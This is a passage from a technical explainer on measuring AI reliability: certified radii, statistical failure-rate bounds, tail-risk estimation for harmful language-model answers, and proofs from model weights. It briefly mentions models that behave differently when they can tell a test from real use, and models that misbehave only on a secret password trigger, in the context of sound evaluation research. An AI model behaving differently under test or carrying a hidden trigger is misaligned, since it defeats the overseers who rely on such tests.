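Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70%, for which they also report an average radius of 14.6 tokens against one attack. They used 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence, so a unanimous vote supports a probability of at most about 0.99993, the same cap as for images. At that probability, even their incorrect theorem gives a radius of at most 7 tokens, so it can't produce the reported average.

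The defence may still be useful. In the tests, keeping 70% of the tokens reduced the attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, with 94.1% accuracy on harmless tasks and a response time of 1.95 seconds. This is good evidence that the defence works against the attacks tested, but at that setting the valid certificate doesn't cover any edits.

### Does the distance cover the changes that matter?

The main objection to certified radii is that they may guarantee the wrong thing. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size contains 150,528 numbers, and brightening the whole picture by one step out of 255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.52. A certified radius of 1, which most current certificates can't reach, therefore doesn't cover a change in brightness that nobody would notice. It also doesn't normally cover a small rotation, a shadow or snow on a road sign.

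Text has the same problem. Someone can completely reword a harmful request and keep its meaning, which puts it far outside a radius of five tokens. A small radius can also include too much. Adding the word "not" is a single edit, but it can reverse the right response, so a system proven to give the same output after any one-word change would get some requests wrong.

Defenders reasonably reply that certificates are useful against a deliberate attacker because they cover every possible change within their radius, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. No amount of testing can cover all of these changes. A classifier that can be fooled by an invisible change has failed a minimum requirement, though passing wouldn't show that it can handle snow.

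Another answer is to choose a better distance. Brau and colleagues note that the argument from margin and slope doesn't depend on pixels, and describe work that applies it to text by counting edits. The verification competition includes three attempts to describe more realistic changes:

- **Camera movement.** The allowed images are those that a camera would record if it moved or turned slightly. This matches a real situation in robotics, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.
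- **Learned distortions.** A second network turns a handwritten digit into slanted versions of itself, and the verifier checks the classifier on everything that this network can produce within a set range. The proof covers real slanted writing only as well as the second network imitates it.
- **Paraphrases.** The designers generate rewordings of a sentence, convert each to a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning, and draw the smallest box around them. The verifier checks that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it.

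Each of these replaces an unrealistic distance with a model of realistic changes. Someone then has to show that the model is accurate, which a proof about the network cannot do.

The objection is much weaker when the inputs are a few physical quantities. One of the competition's oldest problems concerns networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks take five inputs describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and the claims cover whole ranges of these inputs rather than a small distance around one example. An aviation engineer can compare those ranges directly with the situations an aircraft might meet.

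## Bounding a failure rate from test results

When no proof covers a system's behaviour, people can run it many times and count its failures. The count gives a bound on the **failure rate**, the probability of a specified bad outcome on a trial drawn from a specified distribution. Randomized smoothing used a bound of this kind to compute a certified radius from 100,000 noisy copies of an image.

### Before the first trial

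Take the agent that reconciles a company's accounts. To bound how often it makes a mistake, its testers should work in this order:

1. Define the failure, and decide who or what judges it.
2. Define the distribution that the trials come from.
3. Fix the confidence level and the number of trials, and stop changing the system.
4. Run every trial and count the failures.
5. Compute the bound.

Each run has to either count as a failure or not. For the agent, a failure could be a run that matches at least one entry to the wrong payment. The testers also need to decide in advance how to count crashes and timeouts, because it's tempting to leave them out afterwards.

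The judge may be an accountant, a fixed rule or another language model, and its errors affect the bound. If it detects only half of all failures, the correct bound is about twice the computed one. If it wrongly flags one good run in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million trials, and the results can't support a bound of one in a million unless someone rechecks every alarm.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the trials came from. If the testers draw 1,000 ledgers at random from last year's files, they learn about ledgers like last year's. They don't learn about ledgers from a newly acquired subsidiary, or about one that a fraudster wrote to confuse the agent. (A model that can tell a test from real use causes further trouble, which a later section covers.)

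Whether a language model gives a harmful answer depends on chance in two ways, because users send different prompts and the model can give different answers to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models, without any jailbreak. When a model with eight billion parameters always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Neither figure is the probability that a single random answer is harmful, so a vendor who quotes a percentage has to state what it measures.

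The trials also have to be independent. For tests in a simulator, *CORE-RL* (2026) resets everything to a fresh random state before each run, so that nothing carries over. Dependence can be harder to notice in text. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns that using test documents from the same author or prompt can invalidate the calculation. Suppose 1,000 test prompts consist of 100 prompts in ten wordings each. If all ten wordings of a prompt always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 100 independent trials, and their bound should be about ten times as high as it would be with 1,000.

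### What a clean test shows

Suppose the true failure rate is p. The probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. Let δ be the risk of a false bound that the testers accept, so that δ is 0.05 at 95% confidence. They look for the value of p at which a clean test has a probability of exactly δ:

(1 − p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If all n trials are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which a clean test would have probability δ = 5%. If the true rate were higher than p, a clean test would be less likely than that, so testers would report a false bound in at most 5% of such tests.

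If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or about 0.3%. For a reasonably large number of trials n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is very close to 3. Supporting "at most one in a million" therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At 99% confidence it takes about 4.6 million, the figure that *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives for safety-critical software.

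If the true failure rate is 0.3%, the probability of another 1,000 trials without a failure is only about 5%. A bound of 0.3% therefore doesn't mean that the next 1,000 trials will probably be free of failures.

### When some trials fail

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. If k of the n trials fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

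Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)^n, and the formula becomes the one for a clean test. With k = 1 and n = 1,000, the equation is

(1 − p)^1,000 + 1,000 × p × (1 − p)^999 = 0.05,

and its solution is about 0.47%. A single failure therefore raises the bound by more than half.

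| Failures in 1,000 trials | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.69% |
| 20 | 2% | 2.89% |

Similarly, the lower bound is the value of p at which k or more failures would have probability exactly δ. To report both ends as a **Clopper–Pearson interval**, testers give each end half of δ, which raises the upper end slightly. For 1,000 trials with no failures, the upper end of a 95% interval is 0.37%, while the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.30%. Both figures are correct, so comparing two vendors requires knowing which kind each one used.

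*CORE-RL* prefers this interval for safety tests because its guarantee holds for every sample size and every true rate. The best-known alternative, the Wald interval, is guaranteed only in the limit, because it relies on the distribution of the count approaching a bell curve as n grows. It covers about two standard errors on either side of the observed rate, and the estimated standard error is zero when there are no failures. After ten trials without a failure, the Wald interval therefore runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the system never fails.

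Other methods are valid but give higher bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any measurement between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound of 3.9% for 1,000 trials with no failures, about thirteen times the exact figure. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) simulated 200 tests of 200 trials each with a true rate of 10%. The average upper bound was 18.7% with Hoeffding's inequality, 15.6% with a newer method based on betting, and 14.3% with Clopper–Pearson. There's little reason to use anything other than Clopper–Pearson for yes-or-no results from a fixed number of trials.

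### Stopping when the result looks good

These formulas assume that the testers chose n before seeing any results. In practice, testers often check results as they arrive and stop when the results look good.

Suppose a vendor wants to claim a failure rate of at most 0.5% with 95% confidence. A test of 598 trials with no failures would support that claim. The vendor runs 598 trials and, if one has failed, continues to 947, where one failure is acceptable. If a second trial has failed by then, the vendor continues to 1,258, where two failures are acceptable. Each of these sizes would give 95% confidence if the vendor had fixed it in advance, but this procedure gives the vendor three chances to pass. If the true failure rate is just above 0.5%, the vendor will pass at one of the three points about 9.4% of the time, so the actual confidence level is below 91%.

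Checking results repeatedly and stopping at the first rejection raises the risk of a false rejection. A simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) used a standard test of whether a coin is fair, with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a fair coin. Testers who checked after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses and stopped at the first rejection rejected a fair coin 16.5% of the time. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), the risk keeps growing as long as testers keep checking.

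Early stopping can also skew the sample when the trials come from a list of questions. If the list starts with the easy questions, a test that stops early covers mostly easy questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that Inspect, a widely used framework for evaluating language models, shuffles the questions only if the user asks.

### Picking the best of several runs

Starting over after a failure raises the risk of a false bound even more than stopping early. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials, sees a failure, decides something was wrong with the setup, and runs a new 1,000. If the true failure rate is just above 0.3%, each run has nearly a 5% chance of being clean, meaning it has no failures. Over 14 runs, the chance of at least one clean run is about 51%. A developer who reports only that run will therefore falsely claim "at most 0.3% at 95% confidence" about half the time.

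The same thing happens when a developer tests 14 versions of a system and releases the one with the cleanest record. To correct for this, the developer can either test the chosen version again on new trials or divide δ by the number of candidates. *ShiftGuard* (2026) divided δ by 315, the number of candidate rules for deciding which of an image classifier's answers to accept. Supporting an error rate of at most 5% would take 59 error-free examples for a single rule, but takes 171 with δ = 0.05/315. The division is valid even if the candidates share examples, because the chance that at least one of several bounds is false can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false.

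Repairing the system after a failure also creates a new candidate. The old trials show how the old version behaved, and the repair may have introduced a new fault, so a bound for the repaired version needs new trials, counted from zero.

### Tests that allow for stopping

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) argues that nobody can stop people from looking at their results during a test, so statisticians should supply methods that remain valid when they do. One such method is a **confidence sequence**, a series of intervals, one for each number of trials. At 95% confidence, the intervals are all correct at once in at least 95% of tests. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to stop questioning a model as soon as its score is precise enough.

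*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that spreads the permitted risk δ over all possible stopping points. The interval after n trials gets a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The testers can then stop after any trial, for any reason, without exceeding the permitted risk.

This freedom makes the bound higher. For 1,000 trials with no failures, the construction gives an upper limit of 9.5% at 95% confidence. Most of the increase comes from its use of Hoeffding's inequality. Putting the same share of δ into the zero-failure formula gives 1.7%, which is still almost six times the 0.3% limit from a fixed-size test.

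Testers get a much tighter bound if they decide in advance when they will look at the results. If they plan five looks and allow a 1% risk of error at each, 1,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/1,000), or 0.46%, on the failure rate. For most safety tests, a few planned looks are probably the best compromise.

### One failure in a billion hours

Lower target failure rates require more testing, and the most demanding targets are infeasible to test. The standard example comes from aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, supporting this at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single copy of the system. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 342 years.

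In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as 10^-9 per hour. Testing one copy of such a system until it fails would take 10^10 hours on average, or 1,141,550 years. Testing several copies at once shortens the average wait for the first failure to 114,155 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli add that equipment costs rarely allow more than ten copies.

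Fixing faults along the way and extrapolating from the improvement may not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the later bugs cause failures so rarely.

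Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the observer should put the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of running for another 9,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing.

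An observer with a strong prior belief in a system's reliability needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In an example from "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems", someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million from the start. The paper concludes that other evidence, such as a developer's good record, helps to justify such a belief, but by far less than the several orders of magnitude needed.

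The time needed to test for a given failure rate depends on how fast the trials run. A flight computer takes in about ten inputs a second and usually can't be tested faster than it runs in flight. Programs that can run faster than they do in use are easier to test. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* describes a simple test setup that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, 3 million trials take less than three hours on one core.

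Whether a developer can run enough trials on an AI system depends on how long each trial takes. Collecting 3 million short chatbot answers is not much trouble. If each trial is an agent's task that takes an hour, 3 million trials would take 342 years, or about four months with a thousand copies running in parallel. A billion hours of testing would still be impractical.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the debate after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but said that such tests are limited by how far we can trust the simulator and the judge. They also objected to being cited for a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10^-4 per use, below which testing can show nothing. They had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much its owners can spend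 on tests.

### Adding up the harmful branches

If harmful answers are rare enough, ordinary sampling finds none, and its lower bound on the probability of harm stays at zero. A developer who can see a language model's token probabilities can get a higher bound by calculating how probable specific harmful answers are. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a search that gives a guaranteed lower bound for one fixed prompt.

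A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token and each complete path is one answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers would give the exact probability of harm, but there are far too many answers to check. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 10^650 possible 128-token answers.

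Searching a small part of the tree of possible answers is enough to give a lower bound on the probability of harm. Suppose the model starts its answer with a certain token 1% of the time, and then continues with a harmful phrase 2% of the time. The probability of harm is then at least 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. If the search finds harm on a separate branch with probability 0.01%, the total is at least 0.03%, because no answer can follow both branches. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, since probabilities can't be negative.

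The argument assumes that once the judge labels the beginning of an answer harmful, it also labels every continuation harmful. Otherwise, the judge might label an answer harmless because the model later retracted what it wrote, and the branch would no longer count in full.

Harmful branches are hard to find. Nazeri and colleagues collected 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers to the prompt and compared the model's internal activity on the two groups. The difference gives a direction that tends to accompany harmful text. The search repeatedly extends the most promising partial answer, judged by how probable it is and how closely the model's activity on it matches that direction. If this guidance is wrong and leads the search to harmless branches, the sum is lower than it could have been, but it is still a true lower bound.

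This method doesn't need a confidence level either, because it calculates probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample. Researchers can stop the search whenever they like, or run it ten times and keep the highest result, because every result is true. Doing either would invalidate a sampling test.

### A range from six in ten million to five in a hundred

Nazeri and colleagues compared the search with ordinary sampling on a three-billion-parameter model, allowing each method to generate 1,000 tokens in total. Sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower limit was 0, and its upper limits ranged from 0.038 to 0.052. By the formula for a 95% interval with no observed failures, these upper limits correspond to only about 70 to 95 short answers, so they are high mostly because the test was small.

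The highest lower bound the search proved on the probability of harm was 5.95 × 10^-7, about 6 in 10 million. At the settings with that bound, the model gives a harmful answer to this prompt at least once in every 1.7 million attempts on average. Sampling alone would probably have needed millions of answers to find a harmful one at that rate. For the same settings, sampling gave an upper bound of 0.049, about 80,000 times as high, and the true probability can be anywhere between the two bounds.

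A lower bound on the probability of harm can refute a safety claim but never support one. This bound refutes "at most one in ten million" for that prompt. It doesn't refute "at most one in a million", but it doesn't support that claim either, because the search may have missed most of the harm. In one test of another model, the search returned exactly 0, which is compatible with any probability of harm.

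Further tests with a model of eight billion parameters show that the search's lower bound can be far below the true failure rate. In one test, 8.6% of the sampled answers were harmful, which gave a lower bound of 2.4% at 95% confidence. The search gave a proven lower bound of only 4 in a billion. If failures are common, ordinary sampling finds them faster and gives a much tighter lower bound.

The results also depend on the model's sampling settings. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. For the three-billion-parameter model, the lower bound was about 4 × 10^-19 at a temperature of 0.2 and 6 × 10^-7 at 0.8. Another setting limits the model to its K most probable tokens at each step. If the software rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, a bound computed with K = 10 holds only for a model that also runs with K = 10. A developer has to state these settings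 along with the bound, and anyone who changes them needs a new bound.

In most of the experiments, the judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained any word from a short list. A word list always meets the assumption about continuations, because a word stays in the answer once the model has written it. But this judge would flag a refusal that mentions a listed word and pass a dangerous answer that avoids them all. The number is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a listed word appears, but whether it is also a lower bound on the probability of real harm depends on the list.

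### Certificates for a whole distribution of prompts

A bound for one prompt is little help to a company whose users send millions of different ones. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. The evaluator builds a network of related items, such as questions on similar subjects, and writes a short program that picks items at random and turns them into prompts. One example builds three-turn conversations from a chain of related questions, and a conversation fails if any of the three answers is harmful. The system runs the program as many times as the evaluator chooses and computes a confidence interval for the failure rate, typically Clopper–Pearson.

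The result is a guaranteed bound, at a stated confidence level, for the distribution that the program describes. Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that a four-billion-parameter model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. They also found that a model that interprets road scenes responds safely at most 10% of the time when a car is turning right in the rain. Both bounds refute a claim of safety. For a better system, the same method would give an upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound could be no lower than about 3/n from n samples.

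The main advantage of a formal language is that others can read exactly what the trials were. It also makes it easier to keep the trials independent. Each run starts from the same state with new random numbers. External tools, including the judge, must not store earlier responses or change during the test, so a language model acting as judge needs a new session for each run.

### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

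Another way to deal with rare failures is **importance sampling**, which makes them more common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer from this unsafe version by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the unsafe version gives it once in 100. Each time the answer appears in samples from the unsafe version, it counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, and harmless answers count as zero. The average over all the samples estimates the original model's probability of harm.

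Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities near 10^-4 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain 0.05 failures on average, so a direct test would usually find none. Their method was about as accurate as direct estimates from 10,000 samples per request, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct estimates are also rough, since 10 failures in 10,000 trials give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

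The result is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. It is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is correct, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose the original model gives another kind of harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, but the unsafe version gives it only once in a million. 500 samples from the unsafe version will almost certainly not include that answer, so the estimate will leave it out. On the very rare occasions when it does appear, it counts as 1,000 failures and pushes the estimate above 100%, which offsets the many low estimates in the average. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by mixing the unsafe version with the original, but they can't rule it out for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

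The method also requires a reliable judge and access to the model's weights, and each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

### Climbing towards rare behaviour from outside

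*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RareTrap for people who can only send prompts and read the responses. The paper measured two kinds of wasteful behaviour, very long and very repetitive output, rather than harm.

The method estimates the probability of a rare event, here a very long response, through a series of more common ones. It sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets a cutoff. The method then makes small changes to the kept prompts to build a new set in which every response meets the cutoff, and again keeps the top 10%. It repeats this until enough responses exceed the target length, then multiplies the fractions from each step. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the successive cutoffs were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens,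 and 23.3% of the last set reached the target of 6,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 2.3 × 10^-4. It took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number would find about one such response on average. For GPT-5.4 and a target of 20,000 tokens, the estimate was 1.3%.

This too is an estimate with no guaranteed bound. Eshra and colleagues compared it with direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They make no claim about accuracy at rates too low for direct sampling to check. The method also needs behaviour that varies by degree, so that the search can progress from a fairly long response to a longer one. If a model misbehaves only when given a secret password, the search has no intermediate behaviour to follow and would probably miss the password.

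Most of the prompts also don't resemble anything a user would write, because the program randomly combines tokens supplied by a small second model. The safety filter for Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73% of the prompts. When Eshra and colleagues replaced the second model with another, some estimates changed by a factor of up to about 100. They describe the results as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

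| Method | Access needed | Result | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling with Clopper–Pearson | responses only | upper and lower bound | yes, at a confidence level |
| Lumos (Chaudhary and colleagues) | responses only | upper and lower bound for a programmed distribution | yes, at a confidence level |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | token probabilities and internal activity | lower bound for one prompt | yes, with certainty, given the judge |
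| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | model weights | estimate for one prompt | no |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | responses only | estimate for an artificial distribution | no |

Someone who needs a bound can still use an estimate to decide how large a direct test should be. If importance sampling suggests a rate near 10^-4, a developer who plans to prove "at most 10^-4" with 30,000 clean trials will probably not get them, since about three should fail. A test of 100,000 trials should produce about ten failures, which would give a 95% interval from about 0.005% to 0.018%. That interval holds at its confidence level even if the estimate that led to the test was wrong.

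## Proving an error bound from a model's weights

Sampling uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Someone who also has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can sometimes prove a bound on its average performance over every possible input. Such a proof needs no confidence level because it doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled. But proving a bound takes extra computation, and so far the proved bounds are weaker than those from sampling.

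### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a deliberately simple task. A small transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer and about 8,300 weights. The bound is on the share of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible lists that the model gets right. The team trained 151 models from different random seeds and tried 102 proof strategies on each.

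The simplest strategy is **brute force**, which means running the model on every list and counting the errors. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. The record of the calculation is a valid but very long proof.

A shorter proof needs an account of how the model works, which researchers get by reverse-engineering its weights (**mechanistic interpretability**). This model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to into the output, so it usually outputs the largest number.

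The "cubic" proof uses only the broad structure of the model. Gross and colleagues proved that a model of this design gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. For the list 50, 12, 30, 7, the simpler lists have the same maximum (50), the same last number (7), and at most one other value, either 12 or 30. The proof therefore checks only lists with up to three different values, and there are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose three values, however long the lists are. It also assumes the worst order of the numbers instead of trying each order.

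The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking every triple by using the account of attention to treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group, and assuming the worst case for that group. If another number in the list is too close to the maximum, the proof counts the list as an error, even though the model may get it right.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
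| Brute force | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The averaging trick doubles the bound with about the same amount of computation. Suppose a score is the sum of A = 10y and B = −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The sum is always 0, but bounding A and B separately, as plain intervals do, proves only that it is at least −10. The trick moves the part of A that depends on y into B before taking the worst case, so the two cancel.

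Short proofs matter more as the inputs grow. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, 10^21 times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%.

For most purposes, testing a random sample would still be better. At 99.92% accuracy, the model would make about eight errors on 10,000 random lists, which would show with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 0.14%. The cubic proof for four numbers gives a bound of 4.7%, more than 30 times as high, but that bound is certain. The proof also handles the lists group by group, so someone who expects a different mix of lists can reweight the groups and get a bound for that mix.

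### Errors that nobody can show will cancel

Gross and colleagues identify **compounding structureless errors** as the main obstacle to short proofs. Suppose a proof replaces part of a model with a simpler version, leaving 100 discrepancies of either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are as random as coin tosses, most of the discrepancies cancel and the total is typically about 1. If the right answer leads by 5, a total of that size is too small to make the model answer incorrectly.

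A proof can't rely on the cancellation unless someone shows why it happens, and noise has no pattern that would explain it. The proof therefore has to allow for all 100 discrepancies having the same sign. They would then total 10, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer. If the proof overstates the error by a factor of ten at each of three layers, the final bound is 1,000 times too high.

The transformer in the experiment has only one layer, but its attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of weights). Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from these matrices and tried to bound what was left, which looks like noise. For one model, the table shows several bounds on how much the leftover scores can differ for a given last number.

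| Method | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most that the product can stretch any input | 10.7 |
| Use the most that each matrix can stretch an input, without multiplying | 43 |
| Use a cheaper measure of each matrix's size, without multiplying | 2,732 |

A cleverer method gave 7.94, but it still multiplies some of the matrices. Avoiding this multiplication would save more computation on larger models, but the proofs that do so guaranteed an accuracy of only about 30%. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case. That would probably give much better numbers, but they would no longer be proved bounds.

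### How large the models have become

The first follow-ups used toy tasks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Unlike the earlier models, these contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that holds many of a normal transformer's weights. The team found that the MLP approximates an integral by summing rectangles under a curve, one per neuron. This let them bound the MLP's output for all inputs without running it on each one.

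*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 100 small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Other researchers had published two conflicting explanations of how such networks work. A proof based on one of them gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Using a new explanation, Wu and colleagues proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate. Their proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

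For about half of the networks the new proof also guaranteed 0%. When the team inspected these, many turned out not to work as the explanation described. A bad bound doesn't refute an explanation, because whoever turned it into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic, but a good bound is strong evidence for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to grade explanations, partly because they take both accuracy and simplicity into account. (Jaburi also worked on the study of the 100 networks.)

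People had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them and applies it to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all layers with one shared set of features. The error after each layer is then at most

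K × (error after the previous layer) + (new error),

where K is the most that the layer can amplify a difference. The resulting bound is vacuous for the whole model, though not for a single MLP block, and the paper calls the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models".

Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler stand-in for part of a layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a bound on how far such a stand-in can differ from the original across a region built from paraphrases of a sentence. Narrowing the question this way let them work with models of up to two billion parameters. They check each layer separately because the tools can't yet handle a whole model.

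In GPT-2, the proven gap grew in later layers. The real gap found by attacks grew too, so loose proofs can't fully explain the increase. Retraining one stand-in cut the proven gap by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay among the top 20 when the wording changed. These results limit how misleading an interpretation can be, but they don't bound how often the model gives a wrong answer. In this line of work, useful accuracy bounds for whole models exist only for toy networks.

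### Generalization bounds

An older approach gets a bound from the training data. A **generalization bound** is an upper limit on a model's error on unseen data, equal to the model's error on the training data plus an allowance for its complexity. The allowance is necessary because a large network can memorise its training examples, even if their labels are random.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give one of the simplest versions. For error rates, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

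new error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here m is the number of independent training examples, and P is the probability that someone assigned to this exact model before seeing the data. If shorter descriptions get higher probabilities, log(1/P) is about 0.69 times the model's compressed size in bits.

This extends the earlier correction, which divided δ by the number of candidate systems. Training selects from an enormous number of possible networks, and each gets only a share P of the permitted risk.

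Suppose a classifier has a million weights of 32 bits each and was trained on 50,000 examples. Without compression, log(1/P) is about 22 million, so the allowance is √(22,000,000/100,000), or nearly 15. Even if the classifier makes no errors on those examples, the theorem guarantees only that its error rate is below about 1,500%, which is vacuous. To lower the bound to 10%, the developer would have to compress the network to about 180 bytes or collect 1.1 billion examples.

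### The first useful numbers

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed nonvacuous error bounds for networks that sort handwritten digits into two groups. On these images, bounds based on counting parameters are already vacuous for a network with 72 neurons in its first layer.

They used a **PAC-Bayes bound**, which applies to a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q each time it runs. The allowance depends on how far Q is from a distribution P chosen without looking at the data. In a simplified form, it is

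√((KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare the predictions of two theories. With 60,000 examples, a δ of 5% and a divergence of 5,000, the allowance is about 20 percentage points, whether the network has a thousand weights or a million.

The divergence can be small if many settings near the trained weights work about as well. Q can then be broad, and the weights don't have to be specified precisely. Earlier researchers had calculated such bounds for networks with only two hidden neurons. Dziugaite and Roy started from a normally trained network and used gradient descent, the usual training method, to adjust Q to make the bound itself as low as they could.

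Dziugaite and Roy proved error rates of at most 16% to 22% for networks with up to millions of parameters. A sampling bound from images kept out of training was about 3%. The proved bounds also apply only to the randomised networks, not to the ones they started from.

### Bounds for language models

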